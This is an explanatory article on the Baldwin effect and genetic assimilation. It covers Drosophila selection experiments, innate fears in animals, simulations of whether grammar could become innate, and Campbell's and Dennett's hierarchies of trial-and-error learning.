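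Spadefoot toads come closest to meeting all four criteria. Tadpoles of the genus *Spea* can develop into ordinary omnivores or carnivores with large jaw muscles and short guts, and eating shrimp or other tadpoles helps trigger the carnivore form. A related genus, *Scaphiopus*, has no carnivore form, but a diet of shrimp still changes its tadpoles slightly in the same direction and reveals differences between families. The *Spea* carnivore looks like an improved version of this response. In most *Spea* populations, however, diet still influences which form a tadpole takes, so this is mainly a case of accommodation.

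None of this shows how common the process is. A 2023 analysis of gene activity found that assimilation was rare when populations adapted to new environments, although gene activity is not the same as a visible trait. Sabarís and colleagues think there is ample evidence for assimilation in nature but acknowledge that its importance is still disputed.

### What carries over to learning

The fly experiments confirm the genetic part of the Baldwin effect. A population can have the genes for a trait that none of its members seems to show, and a trigger can expose those genes to selection. Selection can then make the trigger unnecessary within a few dozen generations, even though no individual passes on the changes it acquired during its life. The same reasoning applies equally if the trigger is practice or a bad experience, as long as differences in how much of it animals need are partly genetic.

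These experiments do not show how quickly a trait would become genetically fixed in nature. Waddington bred only from flies that had the trait, which is much stronger selection than most natural selection, and he later bred from flies that developed it without heat. In nature, animals that develop a trait without an environmental trigger would have an advantage only because they avoid the drawbacks of learning it, and those drawbacks may be small.

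Heat also acts differently from learning. It disturbs a developmental process that the fly's genes already control, so it is not surprising that other variants of those genes can produce the same missing vein. Learning adjusts connections in the brain in response to particular events, and the genes that make an animal quick to learn a behaviour may not be ones that could produce it without experience. Mayley's neighbourhood correlation may therefore be weaker for learned behaviour than for wing veins, but the fly experiments cannot settle whether it is.

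Learning has one advantage over heat as a guide for selection. An animal that learns by trial and error keeps what works, so the behaviour it acquires is usually useful before selection begins to act on the genes. Waddington's heat shock produced an assortment of defects, and he chose which one to select for.

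## Has a learned behaviour been seen to become innate?

No learned behaviour has been seen to become completely innate. In the closest experiment, fruit flies that could learn which of two fruits to avoid evolved a stronger inborn preference for one fruit than flies that could not learn, but a weaker one for the other. No population came close to choosing correctly every time without learning. Some wild animals have inborn tendencies that their ancestors may have had to learn, but this is very hard to show.

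### Orange, pineapple and quinine

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila*, set up four selection regimes and a control, each with eight separate lines of flies. In every generation, 150 flies from each line spent nine hours in a dark cage with an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly, on which they could lay eggs. The researchers replaced the jellies every three hours and normally bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three. In two regimes they used only eggs laid on the orange jelly, and in the other two only eggs laid on the pineapple jelly.

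In one regime of each pair, the wrong fruit contained bitter quinine for the first three hours. These flies could later choose the right fruit because they were born preferring it, because they had learned to avoid the other, or both. In the other regime there was never any quinine, so the flies could rely only on their inborn preference. The right fruit stayed the same in every generation in both regimes, unlike in the researchers' 2002 experiment. In the control lines, which also had no quinine, the right fruit alternated.

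After 23 and 46 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured each line's innate preference by letting some of its flies choose between the two fruits without quinine in either. They measured learning by giving other flies quinine in one fruit or the other and comparing where the two groups laid eggs several hours later.

The experiment ran for 47 generations. One line died out early, and in generation 27 an accident with insecticide killed off 14 of the remaining 39, including half of the lines in both pineapple regimes. The researchers suspended selection for five generations while the surviving lines recovered. The later measurements therefore rest on fewer lines, some of which may have lost genetic variants.

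At the start, the flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. The table compares lines that could learn with lines that could not. Each P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the opportunity to learn had no effect.

| Fruit favoured | Effect of the opportunity to learn | Generation 23 | Generation 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Weaker innate preference for orange | P = 0.045 | P = 0.023 |
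| Pineapple | Stronger innate preference for pineapple | P = 0.024 | P = 0.20 |
| Orange | Better learning | P = 0.62 | P = 0.004 |
| Pineapple | Better learning | P = 0.072 | P = 0.020 |

The 0.20 for pineapple probably reflects the loss of lines rather than a failure to confirm the earlier result. Without quinine, the four surviving lines that had been able to learn laid between 45% and 52% of their eggs on pineapple, and the four that had not been able to learn laid between 41% and 43%. If learning made no difference, two groups of four would show no overlap only twice in 70 times by chance. When Mery and Kawecki also included eggs from the middle three hours, the difference was significant (P = 0.027).

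### Why learning might help with one fruit and not the other

Mery and Kawecki's explanation concerns how genotype maps to behaviour. Suppose pineapple is the right fruit, and one fly innately lays 40% of its eggs there while another lays 50%. Without learning, the second fly has 25% more eggs in the right place. If learning adds 15 percentage points for the first fly and 5 for the second, both lay 55% on pineapple, and selection favours neither. If learning adds 5 points for the first and 15 for the second, they lay 45% and 65%, and the second fly's lead grows to 44%. By the fitness-ratio criterion, learning would hide genetic differences in the first case and magnify them in the second.

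The researchers had no data on whether flies with different inborn preferences learned differently, so this remains a hypothesis, though it has some indirect support. Among the eight lines that could learn to avoid orange, those that learned better by generation 23 also tended to have a stronger innate preference for pineapple, although the correlation fell just short of significance. The lines selected for orange showed no such pattern.

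A stranger result counts against it. Flies from the pineapple lines avoided pineapple for hours after meeting quinine in the pineapple jelly, but after meeting it in the orange jelly they soon chose just as untrained flies did. Quinine in orange was the only kind of training their ancestors had received. It is hard to see how learning could have strengthened selection if the flies had forgotten the training by the time they laid the eggs used to breed the next generation. Mery and Kawecki suggested that perhaps a tenth of the flies, too few to detect, did remember, and that these had the strongest inborn preference for pineapple. The flies may instead have remembered better in earlier generations, when most of the evolution took place, but Mery and Kawecki tested neither explanation.

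The researchers also considered the flies' habit of laying eggs where others have laid. When most eggs are on orange jelly, this habit could draw a fly with a rare inborn preference for pineapple to orange too. If quinine drove the other flies off orange, the rare fly could follow its own preference, and selection could favour its genes. This would explain why a preference for pineapple hardly evolved without quinine, but they doubted that a 58% majority on orange was large enough to matter.

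### Better learning although the right choice never changed

The starting population showed no detectable ability to learn this task. By generation 46, the lines exposed to quinine could learn it, whichever fruit was the correct choice, but the unexposed lines still could not.

This contradicts the usual claim that selection favours learning only where the right response changes. It agrees with a prediction from Papaj's insect model that learning remains an advantage as long as the innate response falls short of the best one. The flies' innate response was poor. A fly that innately lays only 42% of its eggs on pineapple has a lot to gain from learning to avoid orange, even if pineapple has been the right choice for a thousand generations. The break-even rule between fixing and learning therefore has to use the animals' actual innate response, and a stable environment favours instinct only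 when the genes can produce a good innate response.

The advantage of learning should fade as the innate preference approaches 100%. Mery and Kawecki thought the flies might never get that far, because their choices showed no consistent trend after generation 31.

This limits what the experiment can show about assimilation. No line evolved a fixed innate response, so the experiment could not show whether selection would then have let the ability to learn decline. It also did not start with a population that had already learned the right behaviour.

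The design also created little selection for replacing learning with instinct. Flies laid less than 2% of their eggs on jelly that contained quinine, and eggs from those first three hours did not count. A fly that learned perfectly would therefore have left about as many offspring as a fly born with the right preference. In the berry story, by contrast, a rodent with an inborn dislike avoided illness and so had more time to feed.

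### Evolving what to learn about

Mery and Kawecki kept the right fruit constant, which favours an unlearned preference, and the quinine reliable, which favours learning. Both the unlearned preference and learning increased in the pineapple lines. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, varied both conditions over 30 generations. According to Dunlap-Lehtilä's summary of the experiment, the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved.

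In 2014, Dunlap and Stephens tested whether selection can also determine which kind of cue an animal learns about. As Heyes, Chater and Dwyer describe in *Sinking In*, the flies met jellies that had both a colour and a flavour, such as blue and banana, and some contained bitter quinine. In some lines, colour was the reliable guide. If the blue banana jelly had been bitter, the researchers kept only eggs that flies later laid away from blue, whatever the flavour. In other lines, the reliable guide was flavour, which the flies could smell.

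After 40 generations, flies from lines in which colour had been a reliable cue learned better about colour, and flies from lines in which odour had been reliable learned better about odour. Dunlap told her university's news site (UMSL, 2014) that earlier explanations of such biases had been no more than hindsight, because nobody could watch the biases evolve.

These flies evolved a readiness to learn, which is partial assimilation at most. A fly from a colour line still had to learn which colour was bitter. Heyes and colleagues nevertheless count this kind of result as direct evidence for the Baldwin effect. Their main example is Mery and Kawecki's 2002 experiment, in which the flies also became faster at learning about tomato and apple, fruits their ancestors had never met. It is a fair example if the Baldwin effect includes the spread of better learners. But selection could not have made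 avoidance of a particular fruit innate, because the fruit to avoid kept changing.

It is also unclear what changed in the flies' brains. Flies in the colour lines might have become better at linking colours with bitterness, or just paid more attention to colour. Heyes and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these explanations, in which colour would predict quinine and flavour would predict a change in temperature. If the flies evolved better links, they should get better at learning about colour only when quinine follows, and about flavour only when the temperature changes. If they evolved greater attention, they should get better at learning about both cues, whatever follows.

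Dunlap's own flies are no longer available for such tests. According to her laboratory's page *experimental evolution of cognition* (Cognition on the Wing), the evolved populations died out during the pandemic shutdown, but the researchers are still analysing their data.

### Snakes, bottles and killer whales

Rhesus monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, although their fear is the best-known candidate for a learned response to predators that became innate. *Animal learning as a source of developmental bias* (Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman, 2020) describes experiments in which young monkeys raised in a laboratory feared snakes only after watching adults react to them with fear. Videos of monkeys that seemed afraid of flowers or a toy rabbit did not teach monkeys to fear those objects. In an earlier study, though, monkeys did learn from others to fear kitchen utensils. Blackbirds learn about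 predators by watching other birds mob them, and experimenters have taught them in this way to fear plastic bottles.

Laland and colleagues conclude that monkeys have evolved a perceptual bias that makes snakes stand out, while blackbirds seem not to have evolved one for their predators. The monkeys' bias would be another case of partial assimilation if their ancestors once had to learn about snakes without it.

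Evidence from people also suggests that the inborn part is attention. Infants aged six to nine months show a larger drop in heart rate when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, which indicates interest rather than fear. Lovibond and colleagues showed adults pictures one at a time, some with an electric shock, and then showed them the pictures in pairs. The adults reacted more strongly to a snake with a mushroom than to a mountain with a flower, whether the shock had come with the snake or the mushroom. If people formed a stronger link between snakes and shocks, the reaction should have been stronger only when the shock had come with the snake.

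Heyes and colleagues make a similar case about the rats that seemed unable to link illness with a light or a sound. Later experiments found that rats learn this link without difficulty. They make disgusted faces at a cue that predicts nausea and freeze at one that predicts pain, whether or not the cue is a flavour. So the inborn specialisation may lie in how rats react to what they have learned rather than in what they can learn.

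Even a fully innate fear of a predator would be weak evidence for the Baldwin effect. Animals often don't survive their first encounter with a deadly predator, so they can hardly learn to fear it by trial and error. Their ancestors would have had to learn this fear from others, as blackbirds do. Selection could also have favoured inborn wariness directly, with no learned stage, since any amount of it could save an animal's life.

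Killer whales offer better evidence that learning came first. Different groups specialise in fish, dolphins or seals, and the young learn the speciality from their elders. The groups also differ in genes that affect body form and digestion. Laland and colleagues infer that the customs arose first and then changed which genes selection favoured, which is plausible. They call this genetic assimilation, but it doesn't fit the usual definition, because the whales still learn what to hunt. The genetic change affects their bodies, like the stronger jaws of rodents that learn from their mothers to eat hard seeds.

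### Why the learned stage is so hard to establish

To show that an innate behaviour was once learned, a biologist would need to know how the ancestors acquired it, but behaviour leaves few traces. Comparing living relatives leaves doubt about which version came first, as it does for bodily traits. Even with firm evidence that the ancestors learned the behaviour, the instinct might have evolved later without help from that learning. Heyes and colleagues list this problem among their open questions.

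Experiments avoid these problems but need animals that breed quickly. Forty-seven generations took less than two years in flies but would take at least 47 years in an animal that breeds once a year.

Heyes and colleagues therefore call the Baldwin effect "a promising hypothesis rather than an empirical effect", although they think it probably shaped perception, attention and movement. They also complain that most researchers who apply the idea claim a behaviour has become innate without asking what kind of learning came first or which mental process selection changed. Simpson doubted in 1953 that anyone could prove a case, and his doubt still holds for instincts in the wild.

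Laland and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that social learning can spread a useful new behaviour through a population within a generation, so many animals then benefit from any gene that helps them perform it. They also cite a "small and growing number of studies" of genetic change in response to learning, including work on mate choice and birdsong. But most of their examples show that learned behaviour changed the selection on some other trait. That supports the wider Baldwin effect but not the claim that the learned behaviour itself became innate.

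Social learning could even prevent a behaviour from becoming innate. Griffiths argued that selection cannot favour a trait that makes up for a missing experience if the experience is never missing. If every young monkey grows up among adults that fear snakes, a monkey born with the fear gains nothing. Laland and colleagues accept the argument but reply that social learning rarely gives complete protection. Some young monkeys lose their mothers or meet a snake before seeing an adult react to one, and an inborn fear would help them. The more often this happens, the more strongly selection favours the inborn fear. The laboratory monkeys had no fear of snakes until they saw it in others, which suggests that such cases have not been common enough to make the whole response innate.

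## Did language and other human skills become innate this way?

Nobody has shown that people once had to learn any part of language that is now innate. The Baldwin effect plausibly explains some abilities behind speech, such as fine control of the tongue and breath, because every spoken language requires them. It explains inborn rules of grammar less well, because grammar can change much faster than genes. Simulations suggest that selection could still have produced weak inborn preferences for some kinds of grammar.

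### The argument for inborn grammar

English speakers can ask "What did you eat the bread with?" but not "What did you eat the bread and?", although few parents explain the difference. Noam Chomsky and many other linguists have concluded that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of abstract principles that limits which languages they can learn. Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued in *Natural Language and Natural Selection* that natural selection produced this universal grammar, with help from the Baldwin effect.

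They had to explain why selection would favour one rule over another that works equally well. They compared grammar to the settings that a computer and a printer use to exchange data. Either of two settings works, as long as both machines use the same one. Likewise, a person benefits from using the grammar that everyone else uses, however arbitrary it is.

Pinker and Bloom also answered the objection that a mutation for a new grammatical ability would be useless to the only person who had it. They replied that relatives would often share the mutation, and that people can understand more grammar than they can produce. A listener can make some sense of "lion river children" without any grammar. If some speakers began to mark who was chasing whom, listeners could, with effort, work out what the marking meant. Selection could then favour those who did so faster and more automatically, until the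 ability needed very little learning.

Pinker and Bloom used Hinton and Nowlan's simulation to show that grammar could become innate this way even if it brought no benefit until it was complete. Papineau thinks most supporters of inborn mental abilities ignore this obstacle, but he names Pinker and Bloom as an exception. Pinker and Bloom themselves thought that incomplete grammar is useful, since people communicate with it in pidgins, headlines and the speech of young children.

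They also suggested that the question marks left over in the 1987 model might help explain why languages differ, though this is only an analogy. Once most of grammar is innate, children learn the rest so reliably that selection hardly favours making it innate too.

Vocabulary is a simpler case. It has too much detail for genes to specify easily, and every speaker would need matching genes. People need to learn names for new inventions anyway, and a child who can do that can learn all the other words from the people around them.

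### Briscoe's simulation

Briscoe's *Coevolution of the language faculty and language(s) with decorrelated encodings* sets out what has to be true for language to have become innate this way. Speaking an expressive language has to raise fitness, so that people who learn it faster or more reliably have an advantage. The language has to keep the same patterns while selection acts. Genes also have to be able to encode those patterns in a way that lets small genetic changes bring a learner closer to them.

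His simulated learners inherit 20 settings that determine which grammars they can learn and which they learn easily. Each setting is open, a default that enough contrary examples will reverse, or a principle that experience can't change. At the start, 17 settings were open and three were principles. Whenever one language accounted for more than 90% of conversations, speakers of another arrived and made up about a third of the adults, so the language kept changing. After about 500 generations, the share of defaults had risen by an average of 47 percentage points, and the share of principles by only 4.

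Grammar changed about ten times as fast as genes in these runs. Selection could still favour defaults because the population encountered only about 5% of the possible grammatical variation while a new gene was spreading, so most of the patterns it was adapting to stayed the same.

The condition about genes is a version of Mayley's neighbourhood correlation. Yamauchi tested this condition by making each grammatical feature depend on several genes and each gene affect several features. Assimilation slowed considerably when each feature depended on about half the genes, and stopped when each depended on nearly all of them.

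Briscoe then let a single mutation alter several settings at once in his own model. Defaults still spread, but often because the language had changed to fit a new mutation rather than because the mutation fitted the existing language. This was true of 20% of the successful mutations when each could alter only a few settings, and of 99% when each could alter all settings. In the second case, about a quarter of learners failed to acquire a proper grammar, and every run ended with a very simple language. Briscoe considers this outcome unrealistic because children learn grammar reliably and languages, if anything, become more complex.

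He also concedes that nobody could tell afterwards whether the gene or the grammar came first. This makes his account very hard to test.

### Language as a moving target

The most disputed condition is that patterns must last. Pinker and Bloom cite a calculation by the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that a gene variant giving 1% more offspring needs just over 4,000 generations to spread from 0.1% of a population to 99.9%. In humans that is about 100,000 years. Heyes and colleagues point out that the whole Indo-European language family, which includes Hindi, Danish, Latin and Welsh, arose within the past 10,000 years.

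In *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution*, Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009) used simulations to argue that genes could not have followed such a target. The simulated language has features that can each take one of two values. A learner has one gene for every feature, and the gene either favours one value or is neutral. Learners guess until they match the language, and the fastest have the most offspring.

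*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) gives figures that show why language change is so harmful to biased learners. A neutral learner needs two guesses per feature on average. A learner whose gene makes it guess one value 80% of the time needs an average of 1.25 guesses if that value is correct, but five if it is wrong. The gene therefore reduces the average number of guesses only if the language matches it more than 80% of the time. A gene with a 95% bias would reduce it only if the language matched more than 95% of the time.

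Genes that matched the language replaced the neutral ones when the language stayed the same, but neutral genes took over when it changed, even at a modest rate.

Christiansen, Reali and Chater ran similar simulations in *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language*, with 100 learners and 20 features. Half of the genes were neutral at first. When the language stayed fixed, almost all the genes of the faster half of the learners matched it after 51 generations. With other settings, this took between 23 and 1,045 generations.

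The researchers then made 10% of the language change at random in every generation, ten times the mutation rate. They also let common genes influence the language, since people might gradually alter a language towards what they find easy to learn. Matching genes took over only if the genes determined at least half of the direction of change, and even then only after 835 generations. Christiansen and colleagues concluded that genes would have had to control language strongly from the beginning, which leaves little for the Baldwin effect to explain.

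They got a different result for features that improve communication, such as a larger working memory for language. In this simulation, learners' genes became fixed within 33 to 269 generations, even when all the genes started out neutral. But the scoring always rewarded learners for having more features of the same kind, so selection favoured the same features throughout. The simulation therefore could not show which parts of real language stay useful long enough for genes to become fixed.

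### Could slow or universal features have become innate?

At a rate of 10% per generation, each feature has a chance to change about once every 250 years. Some parts of grammar last much longer. *Some Structural Aspects of Language Are More Stable than Others* contrasts English, which lost most of its case endings relatively suddenly, with Icelandic, which is known for changing little, and notes that parts of the same language also change at different rates.

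The strength of the bias probably also explains part of the difference between these results and Briscoe's. Christiansen and colleagues gave biased learners a 95% preference for one value, so a wrong gene was a severe handicap, whereas Briscoe's learners could reverse a wrong default. In the guessing model, if the language matches a gene 80% of the time, a bias of two thirds reduces the average number of guesses from 2 to 1.8, while a bias of 80% brings no gain. A weak bias can therefore be useful even if the language sometimes changes, as in other cases of partial assimilation.

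Smith describes a related objection, which de Boer and Thompson developed in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*. In their model, a wrong bias no longer harmed learners more than a right one helped them. Moderate language change then often had little effect on whether biased genes became fixed. The outcome also depended on population size and on how far a few biased learners could shift the language. Neither model can show which version is more realistic, because that depends on how much a wrong bias would slow a real child's learning.

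*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* summarises other objections by Számadó and colleagues. They argue that populations with plenty of genetic variation can evolve very quickly, and that the immune system keeps up with most germs although they change fast. But the immune system is a poor model for inborn grammar because it copes with new germs by responding to them during a person's life, which is more like being able to learn any language.

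The earliest languages may have changed slowly enough for genes to adapt to them. In *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity*, Baronchelli and colleagues simulated whether those genes would survive when change sped up. They began with a fixed language and steadily raised its rate of change to 10% over 2,000 generations. Genes came to match the language at first, but neutral genes became more common as change accelerated.

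An early date would at least avoid another objection. Heyes and colleagues argue that if people had adapted genetically to their own languages, Warlpiri speakers in Australia should find English hard to learn, because their ancestors separated from those of Indo-European speakers at least 40,000 years ago. Warlpiri speakers do not find it hard. This counts against any substantial adaptation to particular grammars since the separation, but not against adaptation that all humans had undergone before it.

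A feature of language could have become universal for a reason other than the Baldwin effect and partly innate later. The argument is that universal features do not change, so genes could have adapted to them. Heyes and colleagues call this circular, because the Baldwin effect was supposed to explain why the features are universal. They are right when the argument is used for that purpose, but their objection does not apply if the features became universal for another reason.

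Smith reviews experiments in which volunteers learned a miniature language and reproduced it from memory, and their versions became the lessons for the next volunteers. The languages became simpler until they could no longer express many distinctions. But when pairs also had to communicate, the languages developed parts that combined regularly, so one part of a word might name a colour and another a shape. All human languages combine meaningful parts this way. If learning and communication reliably produce this pattern, it could have remained stable long enough for genes to adapt to it.

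### How culture hides genes from selection

But if people can reliably learn such a pattern from those around them, an inborn version may bring little advantage. When culture causes this hiding effect, it is called masking. For example, technology has let people settle from the tropics to the Arctic with only modest biological adaptation, because it protects those less suited to the climate from conditions that would otherwise have killed them.

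According to Smith, researchers including the American anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggest that some of the abilities behind language emerged as a by-product of relaxed selection in "self-domesticated" social species. If so, selection did not have to favour those abilities directly.

In *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) modelled both masking and the opposite process, in which culture makes a weak bias more important. In the simplest version of their model, a language is either type A or type B. Each learner has many genes, and the proportion favouring A is the probability the learner assigns to A before hearing anything. The learner updates this probability using Bayes' rule and adopts whichever type is more probable. Learners who share a language with more of the population are more likely to reproduce.

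Suppose one learner starts with a 51% probability for A and another with 99%. If what they hear fits both types of language equally well, both adopt A, so the weak bias has the same effect as the strong one. In a mixed community, many learners hear conflicting evidence, and a slight bias that most of them share can be enough to make nearly everyone speak A. As A takes over, genes that favour it help people learn it, so the bias spreads.

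Once everyone speaks A, learners barely need the bias. Suppose each sentence they hear has a 90% chance of pointing to the correct type. After three sentences, the strongly biased learner is right 99.9% of the time and the weakly biased one 97.2%. After eleven, they differ by only about 0.03 percentage points. Children hear far more than eleven sentences, so selection barely favours strong biases over weak ones.

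*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports two runs of the model. In one, the first learners could acquire only the first type of language, and in the other they had no bias. In both, the first generation heard slightly more of the first type. Both populations ended with a very weak bias towards that type, and almost everyone spoke it. A feature found in nearly all languages is therefore poor evidence that children are born with a strong constraint.

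Thompson and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume weak biases wherever culture is involved. This goes further than the model supports, because the result depends partly on learners always adopting the more probable language. If learners instead chose each language in proportion to its probability, the two learners in the example would adopt A 51% and 99% of the time after ambiguous evidence, and selection could favour the stronger bias.

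In a later review, Smith is more cautious and suggests that different parts of the capacity for language may have evolved in different ways. One example is de Boer's simulation of vowels, in which culture strengthened selection. People with a wider range of sounds or finer hearing could use vowels that were easier to tell apart, so they communicated better and had more offspring. The population's vowels then spread out to fill the wider range, which favoured people whose range was wider still.

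### Did selection mainly change attention and motivation?

Heyes and colleagues propose that the Baldwin effect has acted mainly on peripheral processes, meaning perception, attention, motivation and movement control. They think it has had little effect on central processes, which draw inferences and form memories. On their account, people are born with peripheral processes that are better suited to learning from others, but they acquire grammar itself from their culture.

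Speech fits this proposal well. Every spoken language requires controlled breathing and rapid movements of the tongue, lips and larynx, so these demands have stayed the same while grammars changed. *The interaction engine* lists biological adaptations including specialised nerves for breathing and the vocal tract, and hearing tuned to the frequencies of speech, but it attributes most of the complexity of languages to culture. The Baldwin effect could have produced these biological adaptations, but selection might also have produced them without any learned stage.

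There may also be slight genetic differences in how people perceive speech. *Across the Curious Parallel of Language and Species Evolution* describes a study by Dediu and Ladd of two genes active in brain development, *ASPM* and *Microcephalin*. Languages more often use pitch to distinguish words where the older variants of these genes are common, as in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Heyes and colleagues add that *ASPM* variants correlate with how well individuals perceive differences in pitch. The correlations don't show whether the genes influenced the languages or the languages influenced the genes.

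Imitation is a harder test of the proposal, because many psychologists have thought that it depends on an inborn central mechanism. To copy a wink, a child has to connect the sight of someone else's face with a movement of its own face that it can't see. Research in the 1970s suggested that newborn babies can copy facial movements and hand gestures. In 2016, a study in Brisbane tested more than 100 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks old. The babies did not perform any of the nine actions tested more often after seeing that action than after seeing the others. For instance, they stuck out their tongues no more often after an adult had done so than after an adult had opened her mouth.

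A later analysis of 336 results found no difference in method that explained why only some studies had found imitation. A few laboratories were more likely than others to report large effects, and there were signs that small studies that found no effect had gone unpublished.

This is good evidence against a mechanism that works at birth, but not against one that matures later, since innate traits such as adult teeth can take years to appear. Heyes and colleagues also doubt either kind of mechanism because, in training experiments, people quickly learned to connect the sight of one movement with performing a different one. This should have been difficult if evolution had prepared people to learn only matching pairs.

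The evidence for peripheral changes is mixed. Babies pay special attention to faces and moving hands, and humans choose social activities more often than chimpanzees do. Both tendencies would help a child imitate. But Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that these tendencies evolved for imitation, because social motivation also supports care and cooperation, and watching hands helps babies learn to reach and grasp. It is also unclear whether human ancestors had to learn these tendencies, as the Baldwin effect requires.

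Other researchers think that evolution also changed how people learn from each other. According to *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, these researchers propose that humans have distinctive abilities to imitate, and strategies such as copying prestigious people or the majority. In some experiments, infants who see an adult tap a box before opening it copy the tap, even though it has no effect on the box. This shows that infants readily copy others, but the cause could be a strong wish to do what adults do, which Heyes and colleagues would count as peripheral.

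Briscoe's defaults are a more direct challenge to the proposal, because an inborn preference for one grammar over another would affect what children infer from the sentences they hear. Heyes and colleagues accept that culture may favour weak biases like these, but expect stronger ones to disappear unless selection maintains them. The remaining disagreement is whether children have weak biases that evolved specifically for grammar. Finding that a bias affects how children learn grammar would not settle this. As *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out, a brain process may be active when people play chess without having evolved for it.

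## How do natural selection, learning and culture form layers of trial and error?

Natural selection, learning and culture can each produce variants, test them and store the ones that work. Natural selection stores them in genes, learning in brains, and culture in customs, tools and writing. Slower layers supply the tests that faster layers use, and may later store the solutions that faster layers find. But some learning is not trial and error, and animals did not acquire the abilities for learning and culture in one fixed order.

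### Campbell's hierarchy

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every gain in the fit between a living thing and its surroundings comes from blind variation and selective retention. The process requires a source of variants, a consistent test, and a way to keep and copy the variants that pass. "Blind" means nothing indicates in advance which variants will succeed. The variants don't have to be random. For example, a rodent that samples a row of unfamiliar bushes from left to right is searching systematically but still blindly.

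Campbell's last paper, printed in a 1997 memorial issue of Evolution and Cognition, repeats the 1960 argument. An animal that could foresee the answer would only be using knowledge it already had. To learn something new, it has to go beyond that knowledge, where it can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed.

Most tests don't kill an animal, because something milder takes the place of death. Campbell called these substitutes vicarious selectors. Sight lets an animal reject a path without walking it, and disgust makes a rodent spit out a bitter berry before it has swallowed enough to die. The selectors are nested, because each is itself a variant that passed an earlier test. Natural selection, for example, has tested different versions of disgust. By the 1970s Campbell had made this into a general theory of knowledge. Stein and Lipton (1989) describe him as starting from three cases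 of fit that need explaining: organisms, vision and science.

### Four ways to find safe food

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar sequence of four kinds of creature in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes them and criticises their order in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*.

Darwinian creatures adapt only through genes. On the island with the poisonous red berries, Darwinian rodents would have a diet fixed at birth, and the population would come to avoid the berries only as the rodents that ate them died. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error. They try different foods, return to the good ones and stop eating those that made them ill.

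Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action by imagining it. A castaway who finds a dead rodent beside half-eaten berries can imagine eating them, expect to die too, and leave them alone. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use what others have found out. The next castaway can avoid the berries by reading "do not eat" on a board nailed to the shrub. Winfield (2007) explains in *walterian creatures* that Gregorian creatures need not repeat every test, because others can pass on their results.

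| Creature | What varies | What tests it | Where the result is stored | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inborn tastes | Survival and reproduction | Genes | Many generations |
| Skinnerian | Foods tried | Taste, fullness, illness | The animal's brain | Minutes to days |
| Popperian | Imagined actions | A mental model of their results | The animal's brain | Seconds to minutes |
| Gregorian | Advice, recipes, tools | Other people's experience and judgement | Other brains, objects, writing | Minutes to copy, often years to improve |

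Experiments with food show how hard it is to tell a Skinnerian animal from a Popperian one. Between 1913 and 1920, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put bananas out of reach of chimpanzees. According to Cziko's *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, the apes often paused, then raked in the fruit with a stick or climbed a box in one unbroken action. Chickens that had to go round a barrier succeeded only when their frantic running happened to take them to a spot where they could see the way.

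But a pause does not show what an animal is thinking. Godfrey-Smith describes a stricter test. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Skinnerian animal might learn to shake branches, but only after doing so once by accident. An animal that understood the cause could shake the branch straight away. In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows, which are famous for using tools, a puzzle box that worked on this principle. The crows repeated actions that had brought them food but did not invent the new action, while two-year-old children did invent it. Godfrey-Smith thinks people are clearly Popperian and some other mammals and birds may be.

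### How the layers affect each other

Each faster layer judges its results by a test that a slower layer has given it, so it works only as well as that test. Suppose a second shrub reaches the island, with sweet berries that slowly reduce fertility. The rodents like the taste and learn to seek the berries out, so the best learners have the fewest young. More learning cannot correct this, because the rodents judge the berries by taste. Selection would have to change the taste for sweetness or make the animals worse at learning. The Baldwin effect therefore makes a learned behaviour innate only where the animal's test broadly agrees with reproductive success.

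The Baldwin effect moves a solution from a fast layer, learning, to a slow one, genetic evolution, but genetic variation and selection still have to produce the solution again. By contrast, a message from one person to another transfers some of the solution itself, as does training an artificial network on answers that its own search has found.

Godfrey-Smith mentions a possible exception in animals. Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler reported in 2014 that male mice that had learned to fear an odour passed the fear to the next two generations in their sperm, apparently through chemical marks on the DNA. If the finding holds up, it is an example of Lamarckian inheritance, not the Baldwin effect.

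The medium that stores a solution also limits what the solution can contain. Campbell compared stored knowledge to a mosaic of a street scene. The size and colours of the stones restrict the picture, but a material with no rigidity could not hold a picture at all. Genes can preserve an aversion for thousands of years, but they cannot record which bushes are safe this summer. A brain can, but that knowledge is lost when its owner dies unless somebody else has learned it or written it down.

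Writing and tools can also remove the selection pressure for a solution to become innate. If every shrub has a warning board and everyone can read, a child born with an aversion to red berries is hardly safer than any other, though this protection lasts only as long as someone maintains the boards. Learning has the same hiding effect when it masks genetic differences from selection, which makes it harder for the parts of language that children reliably learn to become innate.

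### Belew's simulations with culture

Belew added culture to Hinton and Nowlan's model in 1990. When an individual found the right wiring, its children received a "cultural advantage" that raised their probability of guessing each ? correctly from 0.5 to 0.6. This reduces the average number of guesses an individual with ten ?s needs from 1,024 to about 165.

With culture, the population found the wiring sooner but stored less of it in genes. At their peak, ?s made up about 80% of all alleles and 1s about 20%, roughly the reverse of the result without culture. Belew called the population "something of an 'underachiever'". As many individuals as before were free of 0s, but fewer of them found the wiring. With 16 ?s, even an individual with help finds it within 1,000 guesses only about a quarter of the time.

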